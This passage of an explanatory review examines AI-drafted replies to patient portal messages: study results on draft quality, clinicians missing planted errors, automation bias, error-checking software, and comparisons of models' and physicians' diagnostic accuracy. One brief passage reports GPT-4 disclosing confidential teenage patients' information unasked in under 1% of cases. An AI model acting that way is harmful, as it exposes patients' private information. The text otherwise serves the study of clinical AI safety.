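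The paper's estimate that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26% also needs caution, because the paper treats an F1 score of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in editing and counts a deletion as equal to an addition. In the example above, the clinician would write three sentences and delete eight, instead of writing five from scratch. Whether that saves time depends on how quickly she can recognize the eight as unwanted. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guessed that a draft would help doctors substantially only if they had to edit less than 30% of it.

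### The favorable comparisons

Other studies found much better results. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (2024), Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues had 16 primary care physicians at NYU rate replies to real portal messages without knowing whether GPT-4 or a health professional had written them. NYU Langone reports 344 pairs of replies, but a later review counted 117 human and 126 AI replies, so the 344 probably includes repeat ratings. The physicians found no significant difference between the AI and human replies in accuracy, completeness or relevance. They rated GPT-4's drafts 9.5% higher for clarity and tone and were more than twice as likely to consider them empathetic.

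GPT-4's replies were also 38% longer than the human ones and required an eighth-grade reading level rather than a sixth-grade one. Shorter replies can have other faults. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded test of chatbots on questions about breathing and lung disease, found that Grok 4.1 gave the shortest and most readable answers but did worse at recognizing all the warning signs and at telling patients when to seek help.

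*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* covers eight studies that measured empathy, and in most of them the models did at least as well as physicians. In one, 64 patients who didn't know who had written each answer gave GPT-4's answers an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and expert physicians' answers 2.70.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found 23 studies, all American, 16 of which took place outside live clinical work. They concluded that drafts generally matched clinicians' replies in information and often surpassed them in style. But the drafts did worse on harder questions. In a vascular surgery study, GPT-4 answered all 20 simple administrative questions appropriately and completely, but only 75% of the 20 complex medical ones. In a study of eye clinics,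 specialists judged between 54% and 90% of the AI portal replies appropriate, depending on the subspecialty.

Clinicians make mistakes too, and a fair test would count theirs the same way. Hu and colleagues include one study that came close to this. In it, 13 retina specialists rated GPT-4's answers about as safe as answers written by experts, but the study had only 21 questions.

The most recent comparison, a Mayo Clinic preprint by Cao and colleagues, used 51 messages that radiation oncology patients had sent in early 2026, all of which required some clinical judgment. Six clinicians with access to the patients' records compared Epic's drafts with those of two systems the clinic had built. In both, one model searched the hospital's records and either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reply.

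On a five-point scale for overall quality, Epic's drafts averaged 2.95, while those from Mayo's own GPT-4.1 and Gemini systems averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians thought about 70% of the replies from Mayo's systems needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. Some complained that Epic's drafts offered reassurance without answering the question. Mayo's systems could search more of the record, which probably helped, but they also had different models and looser instructions, so the study can't show which difference mattered most.

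### Why good averages can hide dangerous replies

The Gemini system, which had the highest average, produced the incorrect advice to fast before a PSA test and a draft that mentioned a medication with no record in the patient's chart. Clinicians raised these problems in optional comments. Cao and colleagues did not check every draft for errors, and they state that their results can't establish how often errors occur or which system is safest.

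An average rating barely reflects rare errors. If 1,000 replies average 4.3 out of 5 and a reviewer discovers that one of them could kill the patient, lowering its score from 5 to 1 reduces the average by only 0.004. Such ratings also give a clumsy greeting the same weight as a missed emergency. An empathetic tone can make an error more harmful, since a patient may find mistaken reassurance easier to believe when it is warm.

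Raters also disagree most about correctness, the quality that matters most for safety. In the Mayo study, agreement between clinicians was 0.25 for correctness and 0.61 for empathy, on a version of the kappa scale. A high average score for correctness may therefore include drafts that one clinician considered fine and another would have stopped.

Small samples also make it hard to estimate how often drafts are dangerous. If one draft in 100 were dangerous, a study of 51 messages would have about a 60% chance of containing none. Chen and colleagues reported a risk of death in one of 156 assessments. Even if the assessments were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 6,000 to one in 28. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one draft in 1,000 was dangerous, a health system would need to check about 3,000 drafts and find no dangerous ones.

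Measured error rates also depend on which messages a study includes. Cao and colleagues excluded messages that depended on attached images or on earlier correspondence the models could not read, though real inboxes contain both. Some rare faults appear only in particular groups of patients. Hu and colleagues describe a study of messages from teenagers and the adults who write on their behalf. In fewer than 1% of cases, GPT-4 disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. Researchers would probably never see this fault in a general sample with few teenagers.

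Health systems can learn more from fewer drafts if they select messages by risk, as with sampled review. Clinicians with access to the chart could judge the urgency of several hundred of these messages before they see the drafts. The share of drafts with the wrong urgency would reveal dangerous failures that an average score hides, though it would not be the error rate for the whole inbox.

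## Do clinicians catch the errors before sending?

Physicians who use AI drafts tend to see their own review as the safeguard for patients. In 2024, Hu, Guo and colleagues interviewed 21 physicians who had used Epic's drafts for at least three months (*When AI Writes Back*, 2025). Most had no ethical objection to the tool as long as a physician could read and change each reply before it went out. One compared this to signing off on a reply from a nurse or a trainee. Another worried that overworked medical assistants "may just point and click." But when researchers tested practicing physicians with faulty drafts, most missed serious errors.

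### Four planted errors in a simulated inbox

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues, from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages each, with AI-drafted replies. The physicians, from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area, edited and sent the replies in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which *Medical Economics* describes in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

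One draft misspelled a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. The condition often begins with vomiting and stomach pain.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 physicians missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Between 13 and 15 of them missed each error, and only five dealt with a child's ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply that still contained an error.

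Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. So a health system can't assume that an edited draft has been checked for errors. A reviewer may shorten the greeting and add a sentence about the next appointment without asking whether a vomiting child has diabetes.

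In a survey after the exercise, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 80% said the drafts reduced mental workload. Three-quarters thought the drafts were safe to use, and 70% thought they were accurate.

The miss rates are imprecise because the experiment had only 20 participants. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly range from about 41% to 85%. Four drafts also can't represent every kind of error. Because every physician worked from drafts, the experiment can't show how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis when writing a reply unaided. Some of the misses may have come from haste or gaps in knowledge rather than the draft.

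Review could be better or worse in a real inbox than in the simulation. The simulated patients were fictitious, so the physicians may have been less careful than usual. Clinicians at work also ignore most drafts and send few unchanged. The systematic review by Hu and colleagues includes a live pilot of GPT-4 drafts in which clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, but only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both figures describe the same drafts, clinicians made few or no edits to about one in seven of the drafts they used.

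On the other hand, people in a study know that someone will examine their work. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) also contained a significant error. Serious errors are presumably much rarer in an ordinary inbox, so reviewers there have less reason to expect one.

### Why reviewers accept wrong suggestions

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong suggestion or overlook a problem it did not flag. Researchers first described it in aviation, where crews relied on automated guidance, and later found it in the use of clinical software. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

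Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in mammography, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

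When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. The drop may be a different size in ordinary practice, because nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong and no patient's care depended on the answers.

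A smaller study, also in Sánchez's review, more closely resembles the case of a draft that omits a warning. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer. Similarly, a clinician reviewing a portal draft that discusses stomach viruses but doesn't mention diabetes could overlook diabetes.

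Both of these experiments used images. Qazi and colleagues tested written advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

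Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which both groups had error-free advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the loss on those was about twice as large as the averages show.

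Looking at the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician. A portal draft is harder to avoid because it appears on the screen with the patient's message. Twenty hours of training did not prevent the effect, but the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because no untrained physicians took part.

Several features of portal work could make automation bias worse, including how well the drafts read. Clumsy or confused sentences sometimes warn readers that a human writer did not understand the subject, but a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent text increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

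The larger difficulty may be that checking medical advice takes much the same reasoning as producing it. A radiologist can quickly recheck a marked spot on an image, but a physician looking for the error in the draft about the vomiting child has to set the draft aside and ask what else could explain the symptoms. Once she has read a plausible explanation, she may not look for another. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to AI or to a human expert. So part of the problem may be how people treat any ready-made answer, and a reviewer might also accept a mistaken draft from a nurse or a trainee.

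Review works much better when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking a note remembers the visit it describes, but when checking a portal reply, they often have to work out the right answer first. *For the record* adds that even in notes, omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

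Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Biro and colleagues suggested that the sound drafts in their exercise lowered the physicians' vigilance, since people become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable. A clinician who uses four drafts a day will see a seriously wrong one every two or three weeks if the rate is one in 50, but only about once a year if it is one in 1,000. At the lower rate, she gets almost no practice at catching such errors, and she learns from hundreds of sound drafts that checking rarely turns anything up.

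Time pressure probably also makes clinicians more likely to miss errors. The physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, whereas clinicians at Groningen took about 2.5 minutes for a whole reply.

### How many errors would reach patients?

A simple calculation shows how much protection prior review provides:

errors reaching patients = drafts used × share seriously wrong × share missed

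If clinicians use 1,000 drafts, 20 of them (2%) are seriously wrong, and reviewers miss 70% of those, then 14 seriously wrong replies reach patients. Without review, all 20 would. The 70% is the middle of the range Biro and colleagues found. The 2% is an assumption, because nobody has a reliable figure for an ordinary inbox.

| Situation | Drafts used | Seriously wrong | Missed | Errors sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
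| Example above | 1,000 | 2% | 70% | 14 |
| No review | 1,000 | 2% | 100% | 20 |
| Twice as many drafts used | 2,000 | 2% | 70% | 28 |
| Fewer faulty drafts | 1,000 | 0.5% | 70% | 3.5 |
| More faulty drafts | 1,000 | 5% | 70% | 35 |
| Reviewers miss half as many | 1,000 | 2% | 35% | 7 |
| Reviewers skim | 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 18 |

Halving any one of the three numbers halves the result, so a better model can protect patients as much as a better reviewer. In practice, the numbers also affect each other. If a new model reduces the share of faulty drafts from 2% to 0.5%, and reviewers relax and miss 90% of the errors instead of 70%, the errors that reach patients fall from 14 to 4.5 per 1,000 drafts. But the review itself now adds almost no protection, because reviewers catch only one error in every 2,000 drafts, down from 12.

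This is a problem for a health system that relies on review to justify using the drafts. At 30 seconds each, reading 1,000 drafts takes more than eight hours. That might be worthwhile if reviewers catch six serious errors, but managers would find it hard to defend if they catch an average of half an error. Managers could not safely conclude that review is unnecessary either, because reviewers could catch few errors either because nearly all the drafts are sound or because they have stopped noticing faults.

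Errors may also be less common in the drafts that clinicians use than in all drafts, since clinicians can discard the bad ones. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used software to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford Health Care, written between October 2024 and January 2025. The software counted 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they did not use. Used drafts were less likely to leave part of the patient's question unanswered, contain another patient's data or open with the wrong name.

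By contrast, failures to direct the patient to more urgent care were 1.1 percentage points more common in the used drafts. The Stanford team had expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious faults and let subtler clinical ones through, and they took this result as support for that view. But with 132 used drafts, that difference amounts to one or two messages. The software also examined the drafts before clinicians edited them, so some of these errors may never have reached a patient.

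### Adding a second check

Researchers have proposed or tested several ways to strengthen review, but none of the experiments described below sent its replies to real patients.

The Stanford team built their software as a possible safeguard that would check each draft before a clinician saw it. To list the errors it should look for, physicians and researchers proposed an initial set of types, OpenAI's o3-mini went through 1,000 messages and suggested additions, and a physician revised the result. The revised list has 59 types of error, including "missed escalation of care" and "lack of empathy", in five groups: clinical reasoning, communication and readability, privacy and security, bias and stigmatization, and accessibility.

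The checker is itself a language model. It first reads the patient's message, the draft and information from the record, and decides whether the draft contains an error. If so, it then picks the matching types from the list and explains its choice. In the improved version, the software also searches Stanford's archive for up to five similar messages, preferably to the same physician or department, and gives the model the replies that clinicians sent. For example, if earlier patients on lisinopril who reported puffy lips had received a phone call the same day, the model would have that precedent when it judged a draft that offered only reassurance.

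One physician labeled the errors in 100 drafts. The team had deliberately included many drafts with suspected errors. The checker with past replies matched the physician's labels exactly in 50% of drafts, compared with 33% for the version without them. These matches include drafts in which neither the checker nor the physician found an error. The physician found at least one error in 57 drafts, while the checker with past replies flagged 36.

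The improved checker detected 58% of the individual errors the physician had labeled, up from 29%. But 56% of the errors it reported were ones the physician had not labeled. That many false alarms could lead clinicians to dismiss the warnings, including the correct ones. The checker did poorly on local procedures, some of which the clinics had never written down. A second physician might also have disagreed with the first about some errors, but the study had only one physician's labels.

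If the checker found 58% of the 14 errors that reviewers missed in the earlier example, and clinicians acted on every warning, about six would still reach patients. That estimate is probably optimistic. The 58% covers errors of all kinds, and the ones that reviewers miss may also be hard for software to find. The team ran the checker only on past messages, so they could not see how clinicians would respond to its warnings.

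Qazi's group tested a simpler warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint. Seventy-two physicians trained to use AI diagnosed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors for three of the vignettes. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, a colored traffic light and a rating averaged from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

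The result is encouraging because the physicians kept the model's advice and still reasoned better. However, the researchers had planted the errors, which may have been unusually easy for other models to detect. When a model makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may share it and rate it green. A reviewer who trusts the green light could then check less carefully than she would without it. The researchers also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

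### Changing how clinicians edit

The design of the editing screen can also affect review. In *Editing with AI*, nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in June and July 2025. The questions came from a patient chatbot, but no patients took part in the study. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch and another directly edited a draft from GPT-4o. A third could change the draft only by giving the model instructions, such as "remove the first sentence." Other doctors rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

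| | Writing from scratch | Editing directly | Giving instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that the doctor changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Editing drafts directly nearly halved the average time, but the time was saved on the three-quarters of drafts that doctors didn't change. When they changed a draft, they took about as long as when they wrote the answer themselves.

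Doctors left some drafts unchanged even though they would have given different advice. One draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair in the bath. The surgeon would have said two weeks, but he left the advice in because it was "not completely wrong." A difference of a week may not matter much here, but the same habit would be dangerous if a draft slightly understated the urgency of a new symptom. Another doctor worried that the drafts could "manipulate our thinking."

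However, answers that began as AI drafts received at most about half as many harmful ratings as answers doctors wrote from scratch. Imperfect review of a good draft can therefore be safer than a hurried human reply. But these were standard questions with mostly standard answers, and no one needed to consult a chart, so the comparison is weak evidence about messages in which a patient describes a new symptom.

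The doctors found giving the model instructions less tiring than typing, especially on a phone. It also led to slightly fewer harmful ratings than direct editing, but the doctors had to check that the model had followed each instruction. Five times it did not do what the doctor intended. When asked to remove the third sentence, for instance, it removed the second. The software marked deletions in red and additions in green, which helped the doctors notice these mistakes. If a similar tool removed the wrong sentence from a portal reply without showing the change, the patient might not receive the instruction to call an ambulance.

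### Confirmation questions and planted test errors

A health system could also make reviewers answer a specific question before they can send a reply, such as "Does the patient mention a new symptom, and how soon does she need care?" This would be more useful than a box that says "I have reviewed this draft," which reviewers would probably click out of habit. To answer the question for the woman taking lisinopril, the reviewer would have to go back to her message and think about the puffy lips.

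Asking the question before the draft appears may help. Sánchez argues that clinicians should form their own view first and then treat the system's output as one piece of evidence, though he presents this as a framework, not a tested result. Ten seconds for each of 20 replies a day would add a little over three minutes. The software could reduce this by asking only when a message might contain a symptom, but it would then miss some messages with unusual wording.

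Badly chosen confirmation rules could make doctors less likely to correct errors. *Editing with AI* suggests periodic audits and requiring doctors to justify their edits. But if doctors have to explain only their changes, they have a new reason to leave drafts unedited. Asking them to explain why they accepted advice about a symptom would focus their effort on cases where automation bias is the risk.

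Planted test errors would show whether reviewers are still paying attention. The software would occasionally put a faulty draft in a clinician's inbox, block it if she tried to send it, and tell her what she had missed. Airport security agencies test X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to scans of real bags. If clinicians tried to send 70 of 100 planted errors, the health system would know that its miss rate was roughly 60% to 80%. It could then use that figure in the calculation above instead of the rate from 20 physicians near Baltimore.

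The tests would also make reviewers encounter errors more often, which might keep them more alert. But each test takes time away from real patients' messages, and a technical failure could send a deliberately dangerous reply. A clinic could avoid that risk by repeating Biro's exercise outside the live inbox with its own staff and drafts. However, the clinicians would know they were being tested, so they would probably perform better than they do in everyday work.

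### Letting the AI ask and the physician advise

Google's guardrailed AMIE, an experimental language-model system for medical conversations, gives physicians a different review task. The system interviews the patient about symptoms and medical history without giving individual medical advice. It then sends a physician a summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and the patient gets the advice only after the physician approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports Google researchers' tests of the system in simulated consultations, with actors playing the patients.

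For portal messages, the main attraction is that the system asks questions before anyone proposes an answer. Seegmiller and colleagues found that AI drafts often fail to do this. Such a system could ask the woman whether her tongue had swollen, whether she had trouble breathing and when she took her last tablet, which would give the physician facts that the original message lacked. But the AI also selects the questions and the contents of the summary, and a physician who reads only the summary can't notice an answer that it leaves out. The physician also sees the proposed diagnosis before making her own, as Qazi's physicians did when they chose to consult ChatGPT.

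## How well do language models diagnose written cases, compared with physicians?

In several controlled studies since 2023, language models often scored at least as well as physicians at diagnosing written cases. A physician who approves a diagnosis from a system like AMIE can improve on it only where her judgment is better than the model's, so people who want models to answer patients with less supervision can cite these results. However, diagnosing a prepared case is a different task from answering a portal message, and some of the comparisons put physicians at a disadvantage.

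### How researchers score a diagnosis

A typical study starts with vignettes, which are written patient cases that clinicians usually prepare from real records. Each vignette has a reference diagnosis, the answer that the researchers treat as correct, often because later tests confirmed it. The woman taking lisinopril might appear in a vignette like this:

> A 61-year-old woman with high blood pressure woke with both lips swollen, and the swelling faded over several hours. She started lisinopril 14 days ago. She has had no hives, itching or new foods. Her tongue and breathing are normal.

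The reference diagnosis would be angioedema (swelling in the deeper layers of the skin) caused by lisinopril. Suppose two models each give a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain her symptoms:

| Rank | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food allergy | Angioedema caused by lisinopril |
| 2 | Reaction to a lip product | Food allergy |
| 3 | Angioedema caused by lisinopril | Reaction to a lip product |

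Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis on the list is correct, and top-3 accuracy is the share in which any of the first three is correct. Here, Model B succeeds on both measures and Model A only on top-3. If this happened in every case, Model A would score 0% for top-1 accuracy and 100% for top-3. A physician who reads the whole list could still find Model A's answer useful. But if a direct reply were based on Model A's first diagnosis, the woman might avoid whatever she ate last night and take her next tablet.

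Raters also have to decide what counts as a match. "Allergic swelling" names the right symptom but the wrong cause, and the cause determines whether the patient should stop the drug. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* (2024), two physicians judged whether each of 1,176 lists included the final diagnosis, and they agreed on 89%. Many studies use a more detailed rubric that also gives points for reasoning or for suggesting the right test.

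In the better studies, raters don't know whether a physician or a model wrote the answer. The comparison group matters just as much, because physicians may do worse when they have little time, can't look anything up or are working outside their specialty. Testing physicians and the model in the same study is also better than comparing the model with physicians' scores from an earlier one, because the earlier raters may have been stricter or more lenient.

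### GPT-4 with and without a physician

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that Sánchez's review identifies as the most rigorous test of whether a model helps physicians with open-ended diagnosis. In late 2023, 50 American physicians, almost half of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. A randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4.

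The cases came from a 1994 study of computer diagnosis and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorized them. The researchers also replaced some telltale medical terms with plain descriptions. For example, "livedo reticularis," which points to a small number of diseases, became a "purple, red, lacy rash."

Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Surprisingly, GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly, 16 points better than physicians without it (confidence interval 2 to 30).

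That 92% is the share of available points GPT-4 earned, not the share of diagnoses it got right. Participants filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Judging from the published rules and scores, the maximum was 19 points per case, with up to 12 for the findings and only 2 for the final diagnosis. A physician who recognized the disease at once but noted few findings would have lost points, while a model can write out every finding in seconds.

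The 92% is also based on only three runs of six cases. On the final diagnosis alone, the physicians with GPT-4 did somewhat better than those without it, but the difference could be due to chance.

Nobody knows why the physicians gained so little from a tool that scored so well alone. Sánchez lists several untested explanations: the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Sixteen of the 25 physicians with GPT-4 had used such a tool less than once a month or never. The physicians got no training in writing prompts, while the researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts.

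*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes a follow-up trial, prompted by this result, that used a custom version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with a clinician. If better instructions can close the gap, the 92% is a reason to redesign the tool, but not necessarily to remove the physician.

Goh's group then studied management, or deciding what to do for a patient, in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). Management questions often have no single right answer. In the paper's example of a 2-centimeter lung nodule, a doctor might order an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to return, but only repeat scans for one with a short life expectancy.

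Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 physicians worked on five cases based on real patients, receiving the information in stages. All had their usual resources, and half also had GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored an average of 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for the others, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

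Part of the gain came from writing more, because longer answers tended to score higher. When the researchers adjusted for length, the advantage shrank to 3.7 points. More importantly, the rubric gave credit for correct suggestions but took nothing off for wrong ones, so a reply that gave the woman four sensible pieces of advice and then told her that puffy lips are harmless could still score well. In a separate check for harm, raters judged that 7.7% of the answers from physicians with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% of the others.

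The two trials differed in their tasks, their scoring and the way participants received information, and *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) cautions that any of these might explain the different results. Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the physicians matched GPT-4's management scores because they were deferring to it. That is possible, but matching averages don't establish it, because the physicians and GPT-4 could have been right about different things.

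### A newer model and real emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 series, early "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. *Science* published the study on April 30, 2026, but the models date from late 2024 and OpenAI has since replaced them. An earlier version had a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). The published paper drops the word "superhuman" and adds that o1 did not always clearly improve on older models.

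Five of the six experiments used written cases. The largest used 143 diagnostic puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published since 2021. The preview version of o1 put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of them and somewhere on its list in 78%. A news report could fairly use either number, but readers would get quite different impressions of how often the model was right.

Most of these cases had appeared before the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model may have seen some of the answers. Its list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the percentages imply that there were only about 34 later cases, so the true drop could be as large as 20 percentage points.

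The researchers also gave the model the cases from Goh's two trials and compared its scores with physicians' earlier scores. On the five management cases, the model's median score was 89%, while physicians using their usual resources had scored 34%. Raters scored the model's answers separately from the physicians', so more generous marking may explain some of the gap, though surely not most of it. On the six diagnostic cases, the model scored 97% and the physicians 74%, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

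A smaller result, from 18 teaching cases, is more relevant to portal messages. Given only the first information about each patient, the model listed a median of 92% of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must consider even if they are unlikely. This was not significantly better than GPT-4, fully trained physicians or residents. On the same set of teaching cases, the model got a perfect score for its written reasoning 78 times out of 80, compared with 28 out of 80 for fully trained physicians. A model can therefore be far better than physicians at writing up its reasoning without being clearly better at including the dangerous diagnoses.

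The sixth experiment used the records of 76 patients at the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full o1 model and two experienced internists each gave up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When the researchers asked them to guess, they almost always said they couldn't tell. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

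| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, o1's list of diagnoses was right for 51 of them, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, it led the better physician by only two patients. The model's advantage over the physicians was apparently largest when there was little information, as is usual with a portal message.

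Unlike the vignettes, these records had not been edited for a test. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department." That description is fair for the task he tested, and earlier models had seemed to do badly on such records. But hospital staff had examined the patients, chosen what to ask and written down the answers.

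The comparison group was also very small. Its two internists gave second opinions from text, without seeing the patients, and did not specialize in emergency medicine. The raters gave the same score only 54% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency staff often have to decide how urgent a case is and where the patient should go before anyone knows the diagnosis.

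The list of possible diagnoses that o1 gave when patients arrived also missed the correct one for a third of them. Xing pointed out that the paper doesn't analyze which patients these were. If they were mostly older patients or people who spoke little English, a hospital would need to know that before relying on o1's average accuracy.

### Microsoft's test: asking before answering

In most of these studies, the model receives the facts without having to ask for them. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tried to make the task more realistic by turning 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of interview. The physician or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single diagnosis.

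A second language model, the "gatekeeper," has the full case and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. If the published case doesn't include a test result, the gatekeeper generates a plausible one, so a missing result doesn't become a clue. A third model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and marks it correct if the difference would barely change the patient's care.

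Microsoft also built a system called MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays five doctors who debate what to do next. One role keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, a version that limited the cost of tests was right in 79.9% of cases, and the most accurate version was right in 85.5%. o3 alone was right in 78.6%. The 21 physicians in the comparison group averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%.

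The claim that the system is four times as accurate as physicians comes from these numbers, but the test put the physicians at a disadvantage. The researchers barred them from using search engines, medical websites and language models because the answers were online, but doctors at work look things up and ask colleagues. Seventeen of the 21 were primary care physicians, and the journal picks its cases because they are unusually difficult. In practice, a primary care physician would refer many of these patients to a specialist.

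Two other possible sources of unfairness in the study probably mattered less. First, the physicians worked only on the 56 newest cases, while the models' headline scores cover all 304, but the models tended to do better on those 56, most of which appeared after their training data ended. Second, the judge was o3, the same model that MAI-DxO was using. In-house physicians checked 112 of the judge's decisions and disagreed with five, four of which they considered too strict.

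The most useful part for portal messages is a case that shows the value of a well-chosen question. A patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Used on its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked whether the patient had swallowed any hand sanitizer, was told yes, and confirmed it with tests, at a total cost of $795.

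But the gatekeeper is an ideal informant, because it answers every reasonable question in clinical language. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the study could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. That is a serious gap for a portal, where many symptoms will turn out to be minor.

### The average of 83 studies

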